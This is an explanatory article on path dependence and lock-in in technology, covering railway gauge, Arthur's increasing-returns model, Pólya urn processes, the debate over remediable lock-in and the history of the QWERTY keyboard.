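# Path dependence and lock-in: how far the form of a technology is open to choice

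## What are path dependence and lock-in, and how do they arise?

Path dependence is the lasting effect of early events on an outcome. Lock-in is the state in which people stay with an established choice because each of them would lose more than they gained by switching. Economists and historians use the two ideas to explain why a technology took one form, or variant, when others would have served. Railways can run on wide or narrow track, for example, and cars can run on gasoline, steam or batteries. The variant in use may have been the best one for the job, and would then have won however events had gone. But it may also owe its place to early events such as who moved first, so that a small accident could have made a different variant standard. Scholars have debated which explanation is right for typewriter keyboards, nuclear reactors and cars, and the question now arises for the design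 of advanced artificial intelligence.

History largely explains the choice of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. The economic historian Douglas Puffert traces it to George Stephenson, the British engineer behind the early steam railways. Stephenson had worked with that width on coal tramways near Newcastle, and he kept it for locomotives without reconsidering what would suit them. Engineers since then have mostly preferred a broader gauge, but new lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they had to connect with.

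### Contingency, path dependence and lock-in

The statement that history decided a technology's form can mean any of three things. Contingency means that slightly different events would have led to a different outcome. Path dependence is a process in which early events have a lasting effect. Lock-in means that users now stay with the technology because of the expense or effort of switching. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

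Early events can affect outcomes for a while without changing the long-run result. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, illustrates this with the settlement of the American West. Which regions filled up in 1852 depended on whether farmers, trappers or gold-seekers had led the way in the years before, but people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike. Page therefore distinguishes processes in which history affects the next outcome from those in which it affects the long-run pattern. Only the second kind supports the claim that a technology might have ended up permanently different.

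Lock-in can also occur without any accident. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, thought this was the most common case in practice. A technology suits the conditions of its day, and users and machinery adapt to it. When conditions change, better alternatives can no longer become established. He gave the programming language FORTRAN and the American colour television system as examples, both chosen at first for sound engineering reasons. Evidence that a variant would be ruinously expensive to abandon therefore does not show that it could easily have lost at the start.

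The formal definition of path dependence comes from the mathematics of random processes. Such a process is ergodic if the long-run spread of outcomes is the same whatever happened early on. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, defines path-dependent outcomes as those of non-ergodic processes. He defines lock-in as the entry of such a process into a "trapping region", which it leaves only if something from outside changes the conditions. Microwave transmission did so in the 1950s, when it undermined the regulatory regime of the American telephone industry. Under this definition, a locked-in outcome may be the best available or one that everybody regrets. A regretted outcome can last because each user is content to stay as long as the others stay, even if all of them would be happier switching together. Whether a loss was avoidable is the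 subject of a separate dispute, in which critics of David have sorted path dependence into three degrees.

### Where increasing returns come from

Most explanations of lock-in start from increasing returns, which means that the more people have already chosen a variant, the more the next adopter gains by choosing it. Many goods have the opposite property. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as its use spreads, because the best dam sites are used first.

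Experience is one source of increasing returns. Makers learn to build a thing more cheaply as they build more of it (learning by doing), and users discover faults that later versions correct. Arthur notes that supersonic aircraft improved quickly once designs had spent time in the air. Economies of scale are another source. If a railway's cost per ton-mile falls as its traffic grows, a timely lobbying effort or a new industrial district can shift freight towards rail, which lowers rail's costs and attracts more freight. In another country, similar events could favour road instead.

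A technology's price can fall for reasons other than these effects. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that the steep cost declines of many new technologies come less from scale than from rapid technical progress. If that progress would have happened anyway and helped all variants equally, it gives the leader no advantage. A falling cost is therefore weak evidence of these effects unless someone has shown that adoption caused it.

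Network effects arise among a technology's users. Shy (2010) defines them as cases where the number of others using the same or a compatible technology directly affects consumers' utility or firms' profits. A railway gains from sharing its neighbours' gauge because trains can run from its track onto theirs. Complementary skills and equipment produce a similar gain less directly. An office buys the typewriter that it can find trained typists for, and typists train on the machine that most offices own.

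Expectations can have the same effect before any of these gains exist. A buyer who cares how many others will use a variant in future has to guess, and if enough buyers expect the same variant to become popular, their purchases make it popular. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, concludes that a system could win merely because its purchasers expected it to.

### David's three conditions

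"Clio and the Economics of QWERTY", the 1985 paper on the typewriter keyboard, named three features of a production system that together cause lock-in: technical interrelatedness, economies of scale, and nearly irreversible investment. Railway gauge is an example of how they combine.

Puffert points out that none of the gauge-specific railway equipment of the early nineteenth century is still running, so durable equipment alone cannot explain why the gauge persists. It persists because the parts of a railway are interrelated. Wheels must fit track, and railways hardly ever replace all their wheels and track at once, so they replace each worn-out part with one of the same gauge. Economies of scale across the whole system also help keep the gauge in place, since a line that changed its gauge alone would lose its through traffic. Near-irreversible investment creates switching costs, meaning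 what it takes to move from one variant to another, including retraining people and replacing equipment. The investment can be in skills as well as equipment, and a typist is harder to retrain than a typewriter is to convert.

A technology can become locked in when its parts must work together but belong to many independent owners. The parts can't be replaced gradually because they must match, and replacing them all at once requires the owners to agree and pay at the same time.

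### Arthur's model of competing variants

David's conditions explain why a variant stays in use, and W. Brian Arthur's model deals with how that variant is selected from several. Alfred Marshall had already seen in 1890 that a market of firms with increasing returns would fall to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but he could not say which firm that would be. Arthur treated the start as a random process and followed it adopter by adopter. He reports in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected his paper on the model over six years. The *Economic Journal* published it in 1989.

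Arthur's model makes few assumptions. Two variants, A and B, are open to everyone, and nobody owns, prices or promotes either. People come to the market one at a time, each when an old machine wears out, so they can't wait to see how things develop. Each person picks the variant that offers them the higher return at that moment and keeps it. Half are type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are type S, who naturally prefer B. An observer knows all of this except the order in which people will arrive. That order represents the "small events" of history, which Arthur defines as whatever lies outside the observer's knowledge.

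Suppose returns are constant, meaning that earlier adoptions don't change them. An R gets 10 from A and 6 from B, and an S gets 6 from A and 10 from B. Every R takes A and every S takes B, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. The lead can become large, but it grows more slowly than the total number of adoptions. After 10,000 adoptions a typical gap is about 100, a split of 50.5 to 49.5 percent. In the long run the shares settle at half each, whatever the order of arrival.

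Under diminishing returns, adoption tends more strongly towards an even split. If each earlier adopter of a variant subtracts 1 from its payoff, even an R does better with B once A is 5 ahead, and even an S does better with A once B is 5 ahead. At that point everyone picks the variant that is behind, so neither variant ever leads by more than 5.

Now suppose each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its payoff for later adopters. An S who faces a lead of 5 for A would lose 4 by giving up B but gain 5 from A's lead, and so chooses A. (At a lead of exactly 4 the payoffs tie, and the example assumes that people then follow their taste.) Every later arrival of either type also chooses A, which lengthens its lead and increases its advantage. Likewise, every R chooses B once B is 5 ahead. The lead is still a coin-toss walk, but the walk now ends when either technology gets 5 ahead. Arthur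 proved that this happens with probability one. The two technologies would continue to coexist only if something like an R and an S alternated forever.

At any point between the barriers, A's chance of winning is the average of its chances one step up and one step down. The chance must therefore rise in a straight line from 0, where B is 5 ahead, to 1, where A is 5 ahead. By similar reasoning, the expected wait is 25 minus the square of the lead.

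| A's lead over B | Chance that A takes the market | Average number of adoptions before lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 |
| 1 | 60% | 24 |
| 2 | 70% | 21 |
| 3 | 80% | 16 |
| 4 | 90% | 9 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 |

So two early customers, in a market that may later hold millions, move the odds from even to 70 percent. The order in which customers arrive also matters, not just the number of each type. If five Rs arrive and then five Ss, all ten take A. If the five Ss arrive first, all ten take B. If the types alternate, five customers take A and five take B. The ten people and their tastes are the same in all three cases.

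In the model, the variant that suits more people is more likely to win, but it can lose. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical note on the 1989 article, gives the formula for unequal numbers of the two types of adopter. With the barriers from the example and Rs making up 60 percent of arrivals, A wins about 88 percent of the time from a tie. If B gets 2 ahead, A's chance drops to about 72 percent. A historian who looks only at the winner therefore cannot tell whether it was the variant that suited more people. Arthur also constructed payoffs under which everyone ends up with one variant although the other would have given them a higher payoff.

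The barriers also limit what policy can do. At the moment of lock-in to A, an S prefers A by a margin of only 1, so a subsidy to B just above that would win the S back. By the time A is 50 ahead, the margin is 46, and a small subsidy that could have decided the contest near the start has no effect.

Arthur found the same behaviour as in the example with more than two variants and with unequal numbers of each type. The result weakens if the gains from experience level off, because returns then become close to constant and both variants can keep a share. Lasting differences in users' circumstances can also keep a rival in use. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, shared the market up to the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different cotton and the mule could handle a wider range of grades than the ring.

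### The Pólya urn

Barriers are one way to model how a technology's lead attracts more adopters. In an urn model, this attraction grows gradually. The simplest version is named after the mathematician George Pólya. An urn holds one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the balls represent adopters and the colours represent technologies, each new adopter copies an earlier one picked at random.

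The share of maroon balls always settles down, for two reasons. First, if 60 percent of the balls are maroon, the next ball added has a 60 percent chance of being maroon, so on average the share stays the same, with no pull towards one half or the extremes. Second, each addition shifts the share less as the urn fills. A single draw can shift the share by several percentage points in an urn of ten balls, but by less than 0.01 points in an urn of 10,000.

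An observer can be certain that the market will settle but cannot predict where. In four draws, for example, the chance of three maroons followed by a brown is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1/20. The chance of a brown followed by three maroons is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Three maroons and one brown can come in four orders, each equally likely, so the chance of getting them in any order is 1/5. Every other possible count, from no maroons to four, also has a chance of 1/5. The counts are equally likely for any number of draws, and in the limit so is every share between 0 and 100 percent.

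If the rule is changed slightly so that each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, early draws still affect the next few, but the shares always end at one half. Page calls this version the Balancing Process.

The Pólya urn produces unpredictable market shares, but it does not give the whole market to one variant. For that to happen, a leading variant must attract more than its share of new adopters. In a more general model, the chance that a variant gains the next adopter is proportional to its number of adopters raised to a power *p*. With *p* = 1 this is Pólya's urn, and a variant with 60 percent of the market attracts 60 percent of newcomers. With *p* = 2 it attracts 69 percent, so its share tends to grow. With *p* = ½ it attracts only 55 percent, so its share tends to fall back towards half. Sidorova (2018), in *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback*, states the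 known result that for powers above 1, one variant receives every newcomer after some finite time.

*The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) presents a proof that gives each variant its own clock. A variant with *n* adopters waits on average 1/*n*ᵖ for the next one, so the time it needs to gain infinitely many adopters is the sum of all these waits. For *p* = 1 the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but for *p* = 2 the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … comes to about 1.64. With *p* above 1, each variant would gain infinitely many adopters in finite time, and one of them would do so first. At that instant its rival has only a finite number of adopters, and in the original process it never gains another. *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) shows that, for a general feedback rule, monopoly is certain if the sum of the waits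 is finite and has probability zero otherwise.

Feedback can also produce an outcome between sharing and monopoly. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* describes a range of weaker feedback, with *p* above ½ but not above 1, in which one variant eventually takes a permanent lead while its rival keeps gaining adopters. For *p* below 1, the two shares still converge on one half. One variant can therefore lead permanently without the market having tipped.

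Tipping can also take years to show. With two variants and *p* = 1.5, Oliveira's results imply that a hundredfold increase in the number of adopters reduces the chance that the race is still close by a factor of only about ten. Yet once one side has 52 percent of a large market, its share will almost certainly never fall back to 51 percent, so a four-point lead can be enough to settle the contest.

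### Whether increasing returns are the whole story

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, grounds path dependence in increasing returns. Page objects that neither implies the other, and uses urn models to show this. In one urn, drawing a red ball adds a maroon one and drawing a maroon ball adds a red one, while green and brown are paired in the same way. Drawing a colour never adds more of that colour, so there are no increasing returns. But counting red with maroon and green with brown gives a Pólya urn, whose long-run shares depend on the early draws. Technologies that support one another can create path dependence in this way, and so can limits of money or space that shut out alternatives.

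In Page's other urn, both colours have increasing returns, but a brown draw adds a fast-growing number of brown balls, while a maroon draw adds only one ball of each colour. Brown always takes over, whatever the first draws were. Historians therefore cannot show that a rival technology could have won just by showing that the winner improved with use, or that its users benefited from others using it too. They also need evidence that the rival's returns would have been comparable if it had got the early adopters.

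## When is lock-in a mistake that could have been avoided?

A technology can owe its position to early events without anyone being worse off. Even when people are worse off, they may have had no way of knowing better at the time. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees to separate these two cases from the one they thought would really trouble economists, in which people suffer a loss they could have avoided.

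### The three degrees and the test of remediability

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but causes no loss. Someone who parts their hair on the left on a whim may do so for life and be no worse off. The power system an owner chooses for a factory may determine its machinery for decades, but the owner has no reason to regret the choice if they took those lasting effects into account.

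Second-degree path dependence involves a loss that nobody could have foreseen. Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with an imaginary version of the contest between videotape formats. Buyers settle on one format, and the other later turns out to be capable of far more than anyone had known. The buyers regret their choice, and switching is expensive, but they chose sensibly given what they knew.

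Third-degree path dependence requires that the loss was avoidable. Suppose most buyers prefer one format but don't know that the others do too, so a small lead for a rival format grows until it takes over the market. The outcome was a mistake if some workable arrangement could have revealed and coordinated their preferences at a net gain. It would also be a mistake if users today knew that switching together would leave them better off overall and still did not switch.

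Liebowitz and Margolis call an avoidable loss "remediable", a term they take from the economist Oliver Williamson. Under his test, a critic must describe a feasible alternative whose benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of administering it. Showing that an outcome falls short of an ideal is not enough. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the world need not be optimal, but they put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a market has failed. They argued that by 1995 nobody had convincingly documented a remediable error that market activity kept in place.

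### What it takes for the worse variant to win

A table of payoffs in Arthur's 1989 article seems to show how avoidable lock-in could arise. In its example, everyone has the same tastes and nobody owns either variant of the technology.

| Earlier adopters of the variant | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
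| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

The first person to arrive gets 10 from A and 4 from B, so they choose A. For everyone after that, A offers at least 10 and B still offers only 4, so they all choose A too. If 100 people adopt A, and each payoff holds until the next column of the table, they receive 1,450 in total. With B they would have received 1,750. (Liebowitz and Margolis print 2,090 for B, which does not match the table.) A wins in whatever order people arrive, so the table is an example of lock-in without contingency.

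Whether the adopters have made an avoidable mistake depends on what the payoffs mean and who knows them. Suppose that every user of a variant gets the payoff for its current number of users, as might happen with a telephone network. Then B is better for everyone once more than 30 people adopt. If they all know the table and expect a large market, they can all choose B, and none of them would gain by leaving it. But if people choose without seeing one another's choices, everyone choosing A is also stable, since a lone user of B would get 4 instead of 19. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that fully informed adopters would not get stuck with A, but in this case adopters also need to expect others to act on the payoffs.

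Arthur told Liebowitz and Margolis that he had instead meant each person's payoff to depend only on how many people had adopted earlier, and never to rise afterwards. B's early adopters therefore never recover their loss, and B needs a larger market to make up for it. By the steps in the table, the two variants' total payoffs are equal at 70 adopters, although Liebowitz and Margolis say 50.

But if payoffs work this way, nobody who knows the table would want to adopt either variant first, because waiting brings a higher payoff. People will adopt without hesitation only if they know nothing beyond the current payoffs, and then they choose A. This is an avoidable mistake only if someone else knows that B is better and does nothing about it. Liebowitz and Margolis think that is unlikely, because such knowledge is worth money.

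### How an owner could profit from the better variant

Suppose that a firm holds the patent on B and that nobody owns A. Each of the first ten adopters gives up 6 by taking B, so the firm has to pay them 60 in total. The next ten give up 3 each, so it pays them another 30. The ten after that are indifferent, because B is now worth 10 to them and so is A, which still has no users. A token discount would persuade them to take B. From then on B is worth more than A, and the firm can charge for the difference, up to 3 each for the 31st to the 40th adopter and up to 6 each for the next ten. After 50 adopters it has recovered the 90 it spent, and another 50 could bring in 750.

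Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate the argument with land. Firms often gain from being near other firms, and a landowner can attract the first arrivals with cheap leases and recover the cost from later tenants. Suppose two sites, A and B, have owners who each expect 100 firms. The owner of A can spend at most 1,450 on inducements, while the owner of B can spend 1,750. B, the better site, can therefore win even if its owner is somewhat worse at collecting the gains.

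In *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, a largely favourable review of their work, Lewin (2001) explains why ownership makes such a difference. People deciding whether to join a network ignore the benefit to existing members. An owner can charge those members for the benefit, and so has a reason to attract newcomers. A network without an owner has nobody in that position.

The remedy has limits even when B has an owner. The patent holder in the example must know how much B will improve, raise money on that knowledge, and be confident of at least 50 adopters. And if A had an owner and B did not, the subsidies would go to A instead.

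Puffert points out that the cases cited by believers in path dependence usually involve poor foresight. The economist Kenneth Arrow made the same point in his foreword to Arthur's collected papers, limiting Arthur's approach to situations in which people form expectations from limited information. When neither adopters nor suppliers know that B will overtake A, everyone may choose A and regret it later. This is a second-degree loss, so Liebowitz and Margolis can accept that it happens without giving up their view of markets.

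### David's reply

David replied that his critics had misunderstood the purpose of the term path dependence. He uses it to describe a property of a process, regardless of whether the outcome is good. He complained that Liebowitz and Margolis's first two degrees don't separate path-dependent processes from others. For example, they count a firm that keeps an outdated machine because it has already paid for it as a first-degree case. Yet if the firm buys the best machine when the old one wears out, the early purchase has no long-run effect.

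David thought the third degree was incoherent. It describes people who know they would all gain from switching, even after paying for negotiations and compensating anyone who loses. Rational people would not stay in that position for long. If the definition makes such cases almost impossible, failing to find any is poor evidence that markets choose well.

He also accused Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out Williamson's distinction between remedies that private parties arrange and remedies that a government imposes. Even if users can't organise a switch by themselves, a government might be able to. Its intervention might not be worthwhile, but that needs to be shown.

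David also argues that a switch may be too expensive now even though a different choice would have been cheap at the start. *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David 1999) gives the example of the millennium bug, the fault in computer programs that could not handle dates after 1999, and puts the likely cost of repairs at $300 billion. The repairs were worth making, so people made them, and by 2000 there was little left to remedy. Someone looking only for inefficiencies that remain would miss that cost.

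The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey answered that this sum was small compared with the world economy or with what India could gain from better education and technology. David replied that it was about as much as all foreign direct investment in emerging markets over the previous decade, which nobody would call insignificant. He also asked why only one side had to produce numbers. When returns increase with adoption, no theorem guarantees that a market will end up near the best outcome, so he thought those who believe it does should have to support their claim too.

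### Is a coordination cost a real cost?

Much of the dispute is about how to count the cost of getting people to act together. Liebowitz and Margolis treat it like any other cost. In their view, if organising a switch would cost more than the switch is worth, it is efficient for users to stay with a worse variant.

David considers it circular to infer that a switch would not pay from the fact that nobody has made it. By that reasoning, markets can never fail, because someone would already have corrected any failure. Liebowitz and Margolis can answer that their definition leaves room for failure, since a critic only has to identify a cheaper arrangement that people could have used. This answer works as long as somebody estimates the costs, rather than inferring that they are high from the fact that nothing changed.

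British railways used small coal wagons until the mid-twentieth century, though the economist Thorstein Veblen had mocked them as "silly little bobtailed carriages" as early as 1915. The historian Scott, as reported by Puffert, estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' own control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society a return of about 24 percent. The historian Van Vleck had defended the small wagons as convenient for customers who wanted small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited from them.

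The railways could not profitably replace the small wagons. Collieries and other firms owned many of them, and regulations required the railways either to carry these wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large share of the wagons. After the Second World War the government nationalised both the railways and the collieries, and the small wagons soon went out of use.

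The railways' costs were real, so Liebowitz and Margolis are right that an inferior outcome lasts only when something makes it expensive to leave. But these costs came from rules about ownership and compensation, which a government could change and eventually did. Puffert thinks the wagons may be a case of third-degree lock-in, the kind that could have been avoided. He can't be certain, because Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the rules earlier.

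Liebowitz and Margolis are right that a government that wants to replace a technology should be able to say what the replacement will cost, and not rely on regret about the past. This test is less useful for explaining how the technology became established or what was lost by choosing it. An outcome can be worse than an alternative that was once available and still be too expensive to change, and David is right that this matters to anyone facing a similar choice in future. He suggested that governments sometimes delay an irreversible commitment, rather than pick winners, so that they can learn more about the options. They would have to weigh this against the drawbacks of waiting.

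Lewin points out that neither side can say how efficient an outcome is without knowing how people would have valued products and technologies that never existed. Liebowitz and Margolis similarly complain that nobody can prove or refute claims that a neglected technology would have improved with more investment.

### Laboratory evidence

Scholars often disagree about which variant was better in historical cases. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which variant is better and then watching which one people choose. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, did this with two platforms that worked like rival marketplaces.

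Each market had four people, two of one type and two of another, like buyers and sellers. They chose platforms repeatedly, all at the same time. A person earned more on a platform that attracted people of the other type, and less if it attracted a competitor of the same type. In one version, each person earned 9 points per period after fees if all four used the better platform, and 7 if all four used the worse one. Anyone who switched platforms alone earned only 1, so a group could in principle stay on either. The experimenters gave one platform a head start by making it the only one available for the first five periods, then let people choose freely for ten more.

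Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes a summary in which Hossain and Morgan report that subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty such contests. HKUST (2010), the university where Hossain worked, presented this as evidence that the market always goes to the superior platform.

The experiment does not support such a general conclusion. Bozzo (2009) objected that its payoffs left out learning by doing and the growth of supporting products around a technology. The worse platform did not improve during the five periods when it was the only one available, and subjects had nothing to relearn when they left it. Bozzo thought payoffs closer to Arthur's would easily produce lock-in.

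In *Platform selection in the lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) found that a much smaller change was enough. They ran six sessions with 108 students in Norway, using Hossain and Morgan's original software and instructions. With the original payoffs, they got much the same result. Once subjects had some experience, the better platform kept more than 80 percent of the choices in the version described above. They then raised a single payoff in each version and ran the contests again.

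They raised a payoff on the worse platform. In the version described above, a person who shared that platform with both people of the other type and no competitor now received 24 points before fees instead of 13. No group could settle in that position, because the competitor would gain by joining them. The increase also did not change anyone's best choice in any situation.

Even so, the better platform's share in that version stayed below 30 percent over the last ten periods. Heggedal and Helland explain this by simple learning, in which people return to a choice that once paid well. They also found that a head start for the worse platform significantly reduced later use of the better one. People who know the payoffs and can switch freely therefore often find the better platform, but not reliably. Neither experiment had an owner who could subsidise the better platform, so neither tested Liebowitz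 and Margolis's main remedy.

### Railway gauge: a partial remedy

North American railways adopted incompatible track gauges, which proved costly, and later largely standardized them. Puffert (2000), in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890*, describes how six gauges came into wide use. Early lines served local needs, and few builders expected them to connect. Engineers usually kept to the gauge they had used before. Some choices were more accidental. An Ohio railway reportedly bought a locomotive left over from a cancelled order, partly because the railway's promoters liked the whistle, and built its track to fit.

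Builders of new lines then copied the gauges of neighbouring lines, and by the mid-1860s the eastern half of the continent had nine regions, each with its own prevailing gauge. Puffert reproduced this pattern in a computer simulation in which the builders of each line weighed their own preference against the gauges of nearby lines. The simulation usually produced regions that each had a single gauge but differed from one another, and the resulting map depended heavily on which lines were built first.

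Between 1855 and 1865, a train starting from an average point could reach only 17 or 18 percent of the network without meeting a different gauge. The figure rose to 42 percent by 1870, mainly because new links joined three separate regions that already used the 4-foot-8½-inch gauge. By 1890 it was 90 percent. Long-distance traffic had made a common gauge more valuable, and railways had begun to cooperate or merge into larger systems. They converted about 300 miles of track up to 1864, but more than 10,000 miles in the 1870s and 20,000 in the 1880s.

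The South was the last region to convert. Its 5-foot network more than doubled between 1865 and 1885, and a line that converted alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours. The southern railroads solved this problem by converting together. Gross reports in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* that they changed 13,000 miles of track over two days in 1886. According to *The Days They Changed the Gauge*, workers had hammered in the inner spikes well in advance, so they only had to move one rail three inches inwards. This produced a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard for trains to run through.

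The conversion fits Liebowitz and Margolis's expectation that people who stand to gain will find a way to coordinate. But these railroads were colluding in the freight market, and Gross argues that the collusion may have made the conversion possible. The railroads gained, since a large share of freight on the routes he studied moved from steamships to rail, but their customers paid the same prices as before and total shipments did not change.

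When railways across the continent converted to a common gauge, they did not reconsider which gauge was best. Stephenson's main rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the line that many early engineers copied, had planned a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. Most engineers favour a broader gauge, but the gain today would be too small to justify rebuilding. Elsewhere, gauges still differ. Australia and Argentina each have three regional standards, and Spain has kept its own gauge because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion. Puffert attributes most of these losses to the early builders' inability to foresee how their networks would grow, which makes them second-degree losses.

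## Is QWERTY an inferior keyboard that the market could not abandon?

QWERTY, the keyboard layout named after the first six letters of its top row, is the best-known example of lock-in. In 1985 David argued that the typewriter industry had standardised too early, and on the wrong system. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis answered that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. Scholars disagree about why the inventors arranged the letters as they did, why other manufacturers copied them, and whether QWERTY is worse than the layouts it kept out. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others, because a layout carefully designed for an 1870s typewriter may be a poor one for a computer, and a haphazard layout may be as fast as any other.

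### Why the letters are where they are

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had built a crude typewriter with two friends by 1867. James Densmore joined them as promoter and financier, and in 1873 he persuaded the arms maker E. Remington and Sons to manufacture an improved version. Its letters sat on the ends of metal typebars, which hung in a ring below the paper. Pressing a key swung one typebar up against the page. Two typebars that rose in quick succession could jam. The typist could not see the printing point, so a jam might go unnoticed until it had produced a string of repeated letters. According to David, Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to reduce these jams.

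*On the Prehistory of QWERTY* (Yasuoka and Yasuoka, 2010) dismisses as nonsense the popular story that Sholes wanted to slow typists down. The early customers were telegraph operators, who had to type Morse messages as fast as they arrived. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) quotes letters from 1877 in which Sholes worried about losing fractions of a second on each keystroke.

The Yasuokas think that telegraphy explains much of the layout. The first customer was a telegraph college in Chicago, and the first keyboard resembled the alphabetical, piano-like keyboard of a printing telegraph the college already used. Various people then asked for changes. In American Morse code, for instance, the signal for Z is easy to confuse with S followed by E, so an operator would want S near both Z and E. The letter O moved near the 9 because it also served as a zero. Sholes demanded a central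 place for Y. In 1882 the firm that sold Remington's typewriters moved M and swapped C with X to get around existing patents. The Yasuokas conclude that nobody followed a consistent plan, although some of their account is conjecture. They partly inferred the keyboard of 1870, and the explanation for the position of S is their own.

They also reject David's suggestion that Remington's mechanics may have moved R to the top row so that salesmen could quickly type TYPE WRITER. The company had already chosen the brand name "Sholes & Glidden Type-Writer", which includes letters outside the top row.

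Their main evidence against the jamming theory is that E and R were only 16 degrees apart on the ring of typebars in early machines, even though they are the second most frequent pair in their table of English letter pairs. T and H, the most frequent pair, were on opposite sides of the ring.

Kay (2013), in *QWERTY and the search for optimality*, defends a different form of the jamming theory. With 26 letters on a ring of 44 typebars, some letters had to be neighbours, and Kay argues that Sholes picked neighbours that rarely occur together in English. On a later Remington, the letters with other letters beside them ran Q, A, Z, S, X, D, C, F, V, G, B, H, N, J, M, K, and few words contain two neighbours from this sequence in succession. Kay tested the idea on the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. Typing the book with QWERTY would use neighbouring typebars in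 succession 146 times, or about once every thousand words. With the Dvorak layout, QWERTY's best-known modern rival, the figure is 2,358.

Kay's result is compatible with the Yasuokas' measurements. Neighbours in a ring of 44 are about 8 degrees apart, so one typebar separates E and R. None of the 30 frequent pairs in the Yasuokas' table sits on neighbouring typebars. The table is therefore evidence against the idea that Sholes put all common pairs far apart, but not against Kay's claim that he avoided making them immediate neighbours. Kay's theory also requires that a gap of one typebar was enough to prevent most jams, which counting letter pairs can't show.

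The comparison with the Dvorak layout is a poor guide to the choice Sholes faced, because that layout appeared about sixty years later. He started from the alphabetical keyboard, which Galbraith and Kay report would have produced even more clashes than the Dvorak layout.

Galbraith and Kay searched some 600 letters and other documents from Densmore's papers for direct evidence of Sholes's intentions, but found only a few minor remarks about the keyboard. In November 1872 Densmore wrote that he had to unlearn the old arrangement and was now convinced it made "little or no difference". Galbraith and Kay attribute the lack of discussion to trade secrecy. A drawing in Sholes's 1878 patent shows the QWERTY layout, but the patent does not claim it. They argue that such a claim would have revealed the principle to competitors, who could then have used it to design their own layouts.

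The lack of discussion about the layout is weak evidence of secrecy, because partners who considered the layout minor would have written just as little about it. Two later patents by Sholes are better evidence of deliberate design. Kay argues that together they describe a typewriter that applies the same principle even more effectively.

David's argument is compatible with deliberate design, since he also believed that Sholes arranged the keys to reduce typebar clashes. In his account, chance matters mainly afterwards, when the keyboard's survival depended on the commercial success of one struggling product.

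### How QWERTY became the standard

Remington's typewriter cost $125 and went on sale during the depression of the 1870s. By 1878 the business was close to bankruptcy. David estimates that there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs then multiplied. Some had no typebars to jam, such as Lucien Crandall's machine, which carried its type on a revolving sleeve. The Hammond and the Blickensderfer used a layout called the "Ideal", with the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, where the fingers rest. Those ten letters can spell more than 70 percent of English words.

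David thinks that touch typing decided which keyboard won. It came into use in the late 1880s, and its inventors developed it on Remington's keyboard. Remington's small lead could then grow, as offices chose the keyboard that typists knew and typists learned the one that offices used. New designs made it cheaper for manufacturers to change a keyboard, while typists were investing more in a skill that was hard to relearn, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. By the mid-1890s the industry was converging on a four-row QWERTY keyboard known as "the Universal", and over the next decade the main makers of machines without typebars offered it as an option.

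Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the account that a single typing contest established QWERTY. In July 1888 Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, won a match in Cincinnati on a Remington against an opponent using a Caligraph, which had a different keyboard. In *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in *Reason* magazine, Liebowitz and Margolis report finding many such contests in the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889. McGurrin won one in New York that August with 95.8 words a minute to the runner-up's 95.2. The following February, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, and a colleague reached 129 blindfolded.

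These reports show that McGurrin was not the only fast typist and that QWERTY had serious competition, but not that QWERTY won because it was better. The Caligraph's original layout disappeared even though Osborne's reported speed was well above McGurrin's (the two tests may not have been comparable). Liebowitz and Margolis infer from the rival layouts' failure that they had no real advantage. But David argues that a better layout could fail, so the rivals' failure can't settle whether they had one.

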